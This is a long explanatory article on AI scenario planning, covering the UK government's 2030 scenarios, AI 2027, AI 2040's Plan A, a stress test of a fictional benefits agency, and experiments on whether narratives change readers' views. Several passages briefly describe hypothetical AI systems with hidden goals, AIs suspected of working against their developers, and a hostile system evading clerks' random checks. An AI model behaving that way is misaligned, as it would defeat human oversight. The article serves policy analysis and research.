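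Choosing good questions is therefore the hard part. For example, China could dominate the world in 2050 without growing by 10% in 2023, so a "no" to the growth question is weak evidence against the scenario. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events of their own time would matter. They hope that a varied set of questions will limit the damage from any one bad choice. That is plausible, but their article reports no trial showing that officials who use question clusters make better decisions.

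### Scenarios as conditional forecasts

Adrian and colleagues link the two methods mathematically. They treat each scenario as a conditional forecast, p(y | Aⱼ, Mⱼ), meaning the probabilities of different outcomes y, such as growth rates, if assumptions Aⱼ hold and model Mⱼ describes the economy. They then take a separate forecast of the full range of outcomes, which they call the reference, and look for the weights αⱼ that make a mixture of the scenarios match it as closely as possible:

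f(y) = Σⱼ αⱼ p(y | Aⱼ, Mⱼ)

The weights are probabilities only when every forecast comes from the same model and the assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. The AI example is built to meet both conditions, so its three paths add up to the total risk. Real sets of scenarios usually overlap and leave gaps.

The Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, when a severe recession began, illustrate the uses and limits of the weights. The worst scenario for growth, "Credit crunch", had the economy shrinking by 0.4% in 2008. Adrian and colleagues compared the set with two references from the time. The New York Fed's staff, who were in daily contact with financial markets, had in effect put the chance of negative growth at 25%, and a survey of professional forecasters had put it at 7%. "Credit crunch" got a weight of 24% against the staff's view and about 1% against the survey.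 A scenario about a deeper housing slump got less than 1% against both. Its growth rate was so close to the baseline's that including it hardly improved the match, so the low weight does not mean housing was safe.

The comparison with the New York Fed's figures also showed that the whole set of scenarios was too mild. The staff had built every scenario with one model, which lacked the bank runs and forced sales that can turn a downturn into a crisis. In the calmer conditions of December 2018, the scenarios matched both references well, but the weights still depended on which reference was used. A recession caused by financial trouble got a weight of 7% with one and 0.3% with the other.

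Professional forecasters have been giving probabilities for US economic growth since 1968, but nobody has a comparable record for how often AI companies override their safety staff. An AI scenario writer could still check for missing scenarios by comparing her total with a forecast. Suppose a panel of forecasters, asked only whether an override will happen, put the chance at 30%, while the writer's three paths to an override add up to 18.5%. Either her branch probabilities are too low, the panel is too pessimistic, or the panel has in mind a path that she has left out or underrated, and she could ask them what it is.

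## How are branch scenarios about AI written?

AI scenario writers mostly use one of two methods. Some list the main unknowns, combine them in a grid and write up the most useful combinations. Others start from the present and keep asking what would happen next.

### Starting from uncertainties

The UK Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 from a grid of possible outcomes. With help from more than 70 experts, its team chose five critical uncertainties, factors they judged both highly important and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. For each factor, they described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

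They then used morphological analysis, listing the possible values of several factors and discarding combinations that cannot occur. They compared every pair of outcomes, which left 13 combinations. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each. The analysis could rule out combinations that made no sense, but choosing five of the remaining 13 was a judgment about what officials ought to think about.

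For the June 2026 update, the team separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. That made six uncertainties, which the team scored from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
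| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems well beyond those of early 2026. The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories:

- Progress slows. In Slow Burn, public opposition and legal worries limit the use of AI, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download ("open-weight" models) nearly match the best, which helps small businesses and criminals alike.
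- Progress continues, and AI matches most people at most mental tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits leave the UK.
- Progress accelerates. In Take-Off, the leading system has hidden goals that its developers never intended, and it already controls critical services.

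The team assumed no policy response from the UK government, so that officials could add their own policy and see what it changed. This makes the scenarios bleaker than a forecast would be. In Transformation Economy, for example, British ministers introduce no new policies to deal with mass unemployment. The team also gave no likelihoods, and the mix of good and bad futures doesn't indicate them. They added Augmented Growth, the most hopeful of the five scenarios, to balance risks with opportunities.

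Six factors with five possible scores allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios leave gaps. None combines very capable AI with good security, for example, and an official who read only this set might conclude that the two cannot occur together. The middle trajectory, in which AI completes month-long tasks by 2029 or 2030, may also be too slow. If models can already complete week-long tasks and that length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November results suggest, they would reach month-long tasks by the middle of 2027, at least in software.

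### Adding causes to a grid

A grid can produce a detailed picture of 2030 without explaining how the world got there. Serious AI incidents happen in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but they lead governments to cooperate only in Augmented Growth. The narratives include some causes, such as a stock market correction in 2028, but they do not identify the decision that would lead to one of these futures instead of the other. Without a branch point, an official can prepare for each future but gets little help in influencing which one happens.

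The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to solve this by starting with a grid and then writing year by year. Its researchers listed 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations (2⁹), and looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together. Each of these judgments has a large effect, because ruling out a single pair removes a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations.

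Some of the judgments are debatable. The researchers ruled out an escalating race between the US and Chinese governments in futures without automated AI research, because they thought AI would not otherwise become a national security priority. But a government might start a $10 billion project simply because it feared that automation was coming. The researchers also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, because they considered them less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. An official deciding whether to restrict these models would want to consider such a future. Yes-or-no answers also hide intermediate cases. For example, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which would count as a "no" to automated research.

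The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives. Where two narratives began the same way, the researchers wrote one opening and split it at a distinctive event. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each, again without likelihoods. The researchers had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but outside experts who reviewed the work suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the researchers wrote both endings.

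In the scenario called Plateau, progress has nearly stalled by early 2027, when a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the run disappoints. AI stocks crash, weaker companies close, and most people have time to adapt. By 2029 AI is an ordinary tool that almost anyone can use.

In the other ending the run succeeds, and four months later a second company has an open-weight model nearly as good, which it releases with safeguards that are hard to remove. Governments rely on open models for public services and decline to restrict them. In December 2027 a research collective strips out the safeguards, and hackers use the modified model to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

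The scenario branches on whether a training run succeeds, which no official can decide. The branch with the better technology has the worse ending. The scenario could instead have branched on the later choice that matters for policy, when governments decide whether to restrict open models. Its opening is also wrong, since capabilities did not level off in 2026. The later steps could still happen, because they require only a capable open model and a way around its safeguards.

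### Writing forward in time

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time rather than starting from a grid. They began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. For the years up to 2026, they relied heavily on extrapolating trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For later years, they adjusted the trends by judgment because they expected AI to speed up its own development.

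More than 100 people commented on drafts. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based simulations where participants play decision-makers as a scenario unfolds. These exercises are useful because someone playing a rival government will look for moves that suit it, including ones the author would rather not deal with.

AI 2027 says it was written without a particular ending in mind. The first ending was disastrous, and a more hopeful one was then written from roughly the same premises. The two branches split when a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI system that its developer's own researchers suspect of working against them.

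The authors wrote the disaster ending by asking what was most plausible. For the hopeful ending, they first chose an outcome in which humans stay in control, then asked what would most likely lead to it. The two endings are therefore not necessarily equally likely. The hopeful ending is also not a recommendation, since the authors prefer its decision to slow down but do not endorse many of its other choices.

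Writers who work forward in time must give a cause for each step, but each step also depends on the ones before it. AI 2027 estimates that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. A much slower pace could have given the story's committee months to investigate instead of weeks, and the rest of the plot might not have followed.

### Scenario scrutiny

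The same group uses forward writing to test proposals. In AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the authors challenge anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a detailed, plausible story in which the plan works. They call this scenario scrutiny and give examples of what it can expose:

- Someone calls for the "democratic, multinational development" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. When they try to write the story, they may find that they have no idea who would build the system or how countries would share control of it.
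- Someone proposes retraining displaced workers because this worked for earlier technologies. The story has to include the jobs these workers move into, and how long it takes before AI can do those jobs too.
- Someone wants the United States to beat China to AGI. Suppose it wins by a year. The author now has to decide what it does with that year, and the options range from sabotaging Chinese projects to doing nothing.
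- Someone proposes an international safety agreement and forgets that the countries involved, which would otherwise be racing, will look for ways out of it.
- Someone wants to make AI companies legally liable for harm. In the world of *AI 2027*, a company must choose between using a possibly hostile AI and losing its two-month lead over a Chinese rival. The threat of a lawsuit would probably not settle the matter.

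The group also found a fault in a draft of its own next scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before anyone had invented much of the technology needed to check that the other side had stopped. The group added a crash program to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities too. This is a good example of what the method can do, but it is one case and comes from people who promote the method.

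A supporter of liability could reply that it targets criminal misuse, or that it is only one part of a larger package. The group accepts both replies and asks the supporter to describe a future in which liability makes a difference, then consider how likely that future is. The two sides then debate which future to expect, which is probably what they disagreed about from the start.

The group's main test for realism is a harder problem. The group checks whether each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. One reader commented that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The group allows irrational behavior if the author gives a reason for it, but an author can then excuse almost anything.

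Passing the test also proves fairly little, because a good writer can make a bad policy succeed on paper. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should insist on seeing a blueprint, but shouldn't hire the firm just because it submitted one.

### AI 2040: a recommendation in story form

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own plan as a story, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that developing it would then take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

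The authors contrast Plan A with four other plans, which Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead at full speed |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Does the same and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and under inspection |
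| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies must train new models in the open, but customers' conversations with AI stay private. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s. Then they pause, with AI at about the level of the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make stronger systems safe.

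Plan A also has to account for the deal breaking down. By then the world would have many more data centers than when the deal began, and the race would restart at a higher speed. Kokotajlo guesses that 10 times the computing power would make AI research about 3 times faster, so 100 times would make it roughly 10 times faster. Plan A therefore keeps the new data centers easy for the other side to destroy, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

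The authors recommend the deal but do not predict that it will happen. They do predict the effects it would have, such as extremely fast economic growth. Other parts of the story are neither recommendations nor predictions. The American government makes good choices because the authors decided that it would, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when that benefits them. The authors argue that China might plausibly accept the deal, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Some dates are also assumptions. For example, the authors assume that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, which matches Larsen's median but is later than Kokotajlo expects.

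According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the individual authors give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening and put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Friedman objects that authors cannot test a policy while assuming the political change it depends on. He is right that the story gives little reason to think Washington would choose Plan A, but it can still help readers judge whether the deal would hold once both sides had signed it.

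The story also shows how focusing on one path can leave out others. Nothing important happens in it before the deal with China. Kokotajlo now partly regrets this, because he thinks serious regulation at home is easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He also mentions an option missing from the five plans, in which the United States slows down alone and hopes that China will follow. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out another missing option, in which the US government takes over the AI companies.

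*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends sketching the main branches before working out any one in detail, because the earliest branches carry the most probability. Another critic largely endorses the group's advice but suspects, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, that the story, like most science fiction, makes the future look easier for humans to understand than it will be. The group says that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its method, and that a policy should also work in many other plausible futures.

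### A stress test from start to finish

Stress-testing a policy means checking how it would perform in several futures to find those in which it fails, whereas scenario scrutiny means looking for a plausible story in which it works. The Government Office for Science suggests that officials ask which features of each scenario would help or hinder their policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should change today.

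Suppose that the benefits agency from the first example adopts a new plan in 2027. It signs a five-year contract with one American supplier, whose AI agents will calculate all 120,000 of its weekly payments, and it keeps 1,000 clerks to sign them off. A clerk can check 150 payments a week, or calculate 40 by hand if the agents are not working. Under baseline conditions the plan works, because the clerks can check 150,000 payments a week. (The agency and its numbers are invented, but the conditions below come from the UK scenarios.)

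In Open Frontier, hackers have an advantage over defenders and can automate attacks that last for weeks. If one of these attacks took the agents offline for three weeks, the clerks could calculate only 40,000 payments a week by hand, leaving 80,000 households unpaid each week. Most businesses now use cheap open-weight models, but the agency's contract ties it to its supplier.

In Transformation Economy, AI is fairly secure but unemployment rises sharply. Suppose the number of payments rises by half, to 180,000 a week. The clerks fall behind by 30,000 payments a week, and the director again has to choose between long delays and dropping the sign-off. The agency also has little bargaining power when it renegotiates the contract, because two American companies control nearly the whole market.

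Take-Off is worse because the failure would be hard to see. The agency's records would show that clerks signed off on every payment, but like most workers in this scenario, the clerks can barely understand the recommendations they approve. Hiring more clerks would not help, since they would approve the same mistakes.

After seeing these results, the agency makes five changes:

- If the agents stop working, existing claimants automatically get the same amount as last time. Clerks then have to calculate only new and changed claims, about 24,000 a week.
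- The agency trains 300 staff from other teams whom it can call on in a crisis.
- Every week, clerks calculate a random 2% of payments from scratch without seeing the agents' answers.
- Managers plant known errors among the payments and record how many the clerks catch.
- The contract lets the agency leave early, and the agency tests another supplier's model each year.

It then runs the test again. In Open Frontier, the clerks can calculate 40,000 payments by hand and need to do only 24,000, so everyone gets paid, though some people get the wrong amount for a few weeks. In Transformation Economy, 90 clerks are busy with the random sample, which leaves 1,210 to check the other 176,400 payments. They can check 181,500, so the plan works by a small margin.

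The UK team expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so the agency should test combinations too. If hackers struck during the recession, when new and changed claims had risen to 60,000 a week, even 1,300 clerks could calculate only 52,000 of them. The agency would need a larger reserve or a simpler emergency payment for new claimants.

In Take-Off, the random sample would reveal wrong payments only if the agents could not tell which payments the clerks would recalculate. If a hostile system also controlled the banks or the power grid, changing the agency's own procedures would not be enough. The UK guidance tells officials to separate what they can do themselves from what requires influencing others. In this case, the agency would have to press ministers to limit what such systems may control.

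The agency would also need to know when its clerks had stopped really checking. Take-Off describes clerks' work in 2030 but not the months in which they stopped. Someone at the agency would have to write that part of the story forward, month by month, to decide how many planted errors the clerks can miss before managers halt the agents.

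## Do scenario narratives change what ordinary readers believe or support?

Someone who reads the story of the benefits agency could react in at least four ways. She may feel that it concerns her own life, perhaps because her mother lives on benefits. Researchers call this psychological closeness. She may also think such a failure more likely than before, worry about it more, or decide that the law should require a human to sign off every payment. One reaction does not guarantee another. For example, a reader can be sure that AI will take many jobs and worry about it constantly, but still oppose a tax to retrain the people who lose them.

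In experiments on the public, stories have changed feelings more reliably than views on policy. Researchers often report these changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If a story raises the average answer by 0.5 SD, a typical reader scores higher than about 69% of people who did not read it. That share is 54% for an effect of 0.1 SD and 50% for no effect.

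### Writing a scenario about one's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that helps people write about how a possible event would disrupt their own lives. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 894 American adults into three groups for an experiment on satellite security.

- The co-writers told the program where they lived, how much cash they kept and whom they would most want to reach if the phones failed. An AI model then wrote an opening in which a cyberattack on satellites stopped something they relied on, such as card payments. They continued the story for seven minutes, and the program suggested a few words whenever they paused.
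- The readers got a scenario from a NATO workshop about the everyday effects of a satellite attack, the same text for everyone.
- The last group used the same program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colors.

An earlier experiment, run in April with 1,007 people, used the same design to test the topic of science funding. Co-writers wrote about needing a specialist and learning that the first appointment was 14 months away, because the government had cut grants for training doctors. The fixed text was a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment.

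After the task, everyone answered questions about their attitudes and how close the issue felt. The researchers report how the co-writers differed from the fixed-text group and from the unrelated-writing group. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the effect of the fixed text compared with unrelated writing, which matters more here because most scenarios reach the public as fixed text.

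| Comparison (effects in SD) | Science: closeness | Science: attitudes | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-writing minus fixed text | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Co-writing minus unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Fixed text minus unrelated writing (derived before rounding) | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

Co-writing made both issues feel much closer. It also substantially changed attitudes to satellite security but had little effect on attitudes to science funding, where the difference from unrelated writing could easily be due to chance.

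Reading the NATO scenario also made people expect satellite attacks to affect their daily lives more. Its readers averaged 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.0 for the unrelated writers and 7.9 for the co-writers. The scenario's effect on attitudes was much smaller, at 0.12 SD. The size and spread of the groups suggest a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.28, so the true effect could be zero.

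Even 0.12 SD somewhat overstates the change in support for policy, because the attitude score includes questions about how important the issue is. On the questions about government spending alone, the same subtraction gives only about 0.05 SD. On a slider from 0 to 100 for which way spending on satellite security should go, the unrelated writers averaged 65.7, the readers 67.1 and the co-writers 74.3.

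It is not clear which part of co-writing made the difference, because the experiment tested all the parts together. Co-writers answered questions about their lives, read a personal opening, learned how much depends on satellites, and then wrote for several minutes. Learning may explain much of the effect. When the researchers asked co-writers what had worked, about a third of the substantive answers mentioned discovering that they relied on satellites or had a weakness they had not noticed, such as never carrying cash.

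### Why did attitudes change in only one experiment?

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding. American news outlets had mentioned it about 30 times as often as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in views on science funding than on satellite security. Co-writing had a 0.32 SD larger effect on attitudes than the fixed story among people who said they knew little about science funding, and the difference was zero among everyone else.

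That explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The science study measured attitudes with only two questions, and one of them, which asked how much people felt they had benefited from American science over the past decade, had little to do with policy.

If the explanation is right, an AI scenario should change policy views most when it concerns a risk that readers haven't heard much about. Readers are now familiar with AI in general, but a particular danger, such as managers overriding their safety staff, may still be new to them.

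### Closeness and immersion

Many advocates of storytelling expect it to work through immersion, which psychologists call "narrative transportation". A reader absorbed in a story pictures the scene, feels something and is less inclined to argue. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured immersion by asking people whether they could picture themselves in the scene, felt mentally involved, wanted to know what came next and were emotionally affected.

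They then used a statistical model to split up the advantage of co-writing over the fixed texts. About 0.15 SD of the effect on attitudes came through closeness alone, 0.05 SD through closeness and then immersion, and almost none through immersion alone. On this account, a story persuades more by showing people that an issue affects them than by gripping them.

The results for the cancer story fit this view of immersion. Its readers found it more emotionally affecting than other participants found the NATO scenario or the stories they co-wrote, but their attitudes to science funding were no more favorable than those of people who had written about celebrities and colors.

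The evidence that closeness itself changes attitudes is weaker. The researchers measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, and someone who already cares about satellite security will probably also say that it feels relevant to her. The fixed texts allow a rough check. In the satellite experiment, people who scored 1 SD higher on closeness scored 0.62 SD higher on attitudes. If closeness had caused all of that difference, the NATO scenario's 0.52 SD gain in closeness should have raised attitudes by about 0.32 SD (0.52 × 0.62), but they rose by 0.12 SD. For the cancer story, the same reasoning predicts a gain of 0.18 SD, but attitudes did not rise. Making a risk feel closer may therefore not produce a matching rise in support.

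Some participants also described how a personal story can obscure a political point. One in eight complaints in the science experiment came from people who had focused on their own medical problem and lost sight of funding policy. In the satellite experiment, one in six complaints was that the story did not explain how the attack caused the trouble or how anyone could have prevented it. A branch scenario might do better because it is built around a decision that someone could have made differently, but neither experiment tested one.

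Details both helped and hurt the stories. The 14-month wait was among the things people praised most often and also among those they criticized most often, because some found it unbelievable. The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible. One participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

### Letters from two futures

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested something closer in form to a branch scenario. They showed American parents two versions of 2050 that branch on whether most of the public supports or rejects a package of climate policies. Forests recover and energy is cheap if the public supports the policies, while rejecting them leads to smog, power cuts and very expensive food.

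Parents were randomly assigned to read one of three formats: a plain status report in bullet points, letters from an unnamed person living in 2050, or letters signed by their own child, with details such as the child's name and city. In the good future, the child mentions a wedding held under trees that the policies had paid for. In the bad one, the wedding had to be indoors because of the air.

Among the 1,654 parents in the analysis, the letters increased empathy with people living in 2050. Average empathy on a seven-point scale was 5.3 after the report, 5.9 after the stranger's letters and 5.8 after the child's. Support for the policy package hardly differed, averaging 5.78 out of 7 after both the report and the stranger's letters, and 5.73 after the child's. At the end, the parents could donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and 46% did so after the report, 50% after the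 stranger's letters and 51% after the child's. Differences of that size could be chance.

In the trial, telling the two futures as a story added little or nothing to policy support compared with listing the same outcomes. The confidence intervals rule out a gain in support of more than about 0.1 SD, but they allow for an increase in donations of up to 9 or 10 percentage points. Policy support was high to begin with, which limited how much it could rise. Because the comparison group also read about both futures, the trial cannot show whether learning about them changed anyone's mind.

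The trial gives another reason to doubt that empathy increases support for policies. Parents who scored one point higher on empathy scored 0.52 points higher on support for the policies. The stranger's letters raised empathy by 0.63 points, so if empathy caused support, they should have raised support by about a third of a point, but they did not raise it at all. Either something else about the letters reduced support by a similar amount, or parents who care about the future simply tend to score high on both.

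One possible opposing effect is that the letters made the good future seem less likely. Parents rated its likelihood lower after reading the letters than after reading the report, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The perceived likelihood of the bad future barely changed. This analysis was unplanned, so the result needs to be replicated. It is surprising because people usually expect vivid stories to make events seem more likely.

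The letters' content suggests an explanation. The report mostly lists conditions in 2050, while the letters from the bad future also explain how the policies failed: industry fought the taxes, misinformation spread and politicians reversed agreed cuts to military budgets. Parents may have found that account convincing. A detailed account of how reform fails could persuade readers that reform is hopeless, even when it is meant to make them demand reform.

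### The parents who did not read both futures

The researchers recruited 3,000 parents, and 2,422 passed checks for attention and data quality. Of these, 1,654 (68%) opened both futures. The researchers had decided in advance to analyze only this group, because the others had not received the full treatment.

This weakens the comparison, because the parents chose what to open after they had been randomly assigned. The final groups contained 659 people who read the report, 515 who read the stranger's letters and 480 who read the child's. If the 2,422 parents were split evenly, about 82% of the report group stayed in the analysis, but only 64% and 59% of the letter groups did. The letters were longer, so the people who opened both may have been more patient, or more interested in the future, than those who opened both short reports, which could explain some of the difference in empathy.

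The remaining parents had broadly similar background characteristics across the groups, which is reassuring but does not rule out a difference in interest. Analyzing everyone the researchers had randomized, regardless of what they read, would have dealt with the problem, but the paper does not include such an analysis.

Nearly a third of paid participants did not open both halves of a short two-part scenario. Readers of a long AI narrative with two endings are not paid to finish, and those who stop after the first ending may take away a message quite different from the intended one.

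### Headlines, dates and short stories about AI

Experiments on AI risk have mostly used much shorter material. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Most groups read five headlines with opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. The remaining participants read no headlines.

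The headlines about survival made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so they could give a higher rating because they had come to think a catastrophe was possible, even if they didn't think it would happen.

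Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms that AI already does, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had seen the survival headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant difference, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. These results are mildly good news for scenario writers, whom critics accuse of drawing attention away from today's problems, though five headlines may distract people less than a long and frightening story. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies in the second experiment, but they do not report the results in the main article.

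In a March 2024 experiment, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found that telling Americans when AI might be able to replace workers left their support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies essentially the same. They told some of 2,440 adults that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the others no date, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The result is relevant to scenarios because their writers often hope that an early date will make readers take a risk seriously.

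The university's account is inconsistent about worry. In one place the university says that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, and in another that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. If so, a dramatic date could make a scenario less credible, but the account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

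Another experiment came closest of the AI studies to testing narrative, because it used very short stories. Researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one story each about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, while others described the scale of the problem with statistics. Every story raised concern, but those with an individual victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about an AI-designed nerve agent that harms an identifiable person, was also the only one set in an imagined future. The results support putting a person in the story if the aim is to raise concern. The experiment did not test whether the extra concern led to support for any policy, and none of the stories had a branch.

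Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four short messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. One message written like a personal story, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down its theme's average.

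This method ranks messages against one another but cannot show that any of them works. A message about jobs could win every comparison without changing anyone's views, and the lowest-ranked message could still have some effect. The messages tested were also single sentences rather than narratives. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public can easily dismiss *AI 2027* because people find exponential growth hard to grasp, which makes the story feel unrealistic. They may be right, but they did not test this by showing the story to readers.

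### Surveys before and after

Larger changes in belief appear in surveys that question the same people before and after they hear about AI risk. These surveys are weaker evidence because they have no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the material. People who answer the same question twice within an hour can also usually guess how the organizers expect their answers to change, and may answer accordingly.

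The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed news articles or videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The organization did not check how long the change lasted.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares himself spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of advanced AI, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimates, 7% lowered them, and the rest did not change them. The respondents had chosen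 to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

Newcomers and experts in the audience gave similar answers before the event but responded to it differently, and this difference is more informative than the average. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The groups are tiny, but the difference agrees with the finding on science funding that people are easier to influence when a topic is new to them. It also gives some reason to test experts and officials separately. The results of both surveys provide little evidence about stories with a branch point, because people heard or read arguments and news reports, not scenarios.

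### A trial that seems to be missing

A brief search turned up no trial that gave ordinary readers a full branching AI scenario and compared them with people who had not read one. The nearest was *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small experiment with 42 people from a LessWrong group on Telegram. About half were first asked to imagine being the US president and learning that China had made a breakthrough in AI. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. With about 21 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 SD or larger, far above any effect of a fixed text in the studies above. The participants are also likely to have already read a lot about AI.

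*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a survey experiment registered for June 2026, may add more evidence on policy views. It randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and measures support for AI regulation, among other outcomes.

None of the experiments described here reports a follow-up with participants days or weeks later. This is a serious gap because laws take months or years to pass, and a change of mind that fades within days will not affect them.

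A proper trial would not be hard to design. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read a scenario with both endings, the same scenario with only one ending, a plain report of the same events, or something unrelated. They would ask separately how close the events felt, how likely they seemed, how concerned participants were, and whether they supported particular policies. The analysis would include everyone assigned to a group, and the researchers would repeat the questions a month later.

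The main difficulty is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people. The NATO scenario seems to have shifted attitudes by 0.12 SD. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,100 people per group, or 4,400 across four groups, plus extra to cover those who do not return after a month. The satellite experiment had about 300 per group, too few to measure such a small effect well. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment alone.

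## Do scenarios change the judgment of experts and officials?

Officials differ from survey participants in ways that could weaken a scenario's effect. The director of the benefits agency already knows how much depends on her clerks' sign-off, so she would learn less from a story about it than a claimant would. She may have defended the current rules in public. She has to weigh any new safeguard against everything else her budget could pay for, while a survey participant can support it without giving anything up. She may never see the story, because her staff decide what reaches her. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, cite an earlier study in which policymakers said they read only 27% of what they received in detail and never got to another 35%.

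A scenario could affect an official more than a claimant, because the official can do something about the risk. Only tests on officials can settle the question. Few such tests exist, and most did not use branch scenarios.

### Transport planners and the future of freight

The closest test comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran three one-day workshops at US transport agencies that wanted advice on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited people who knew the region, mostly government planners and executives from freight and consulting firms.

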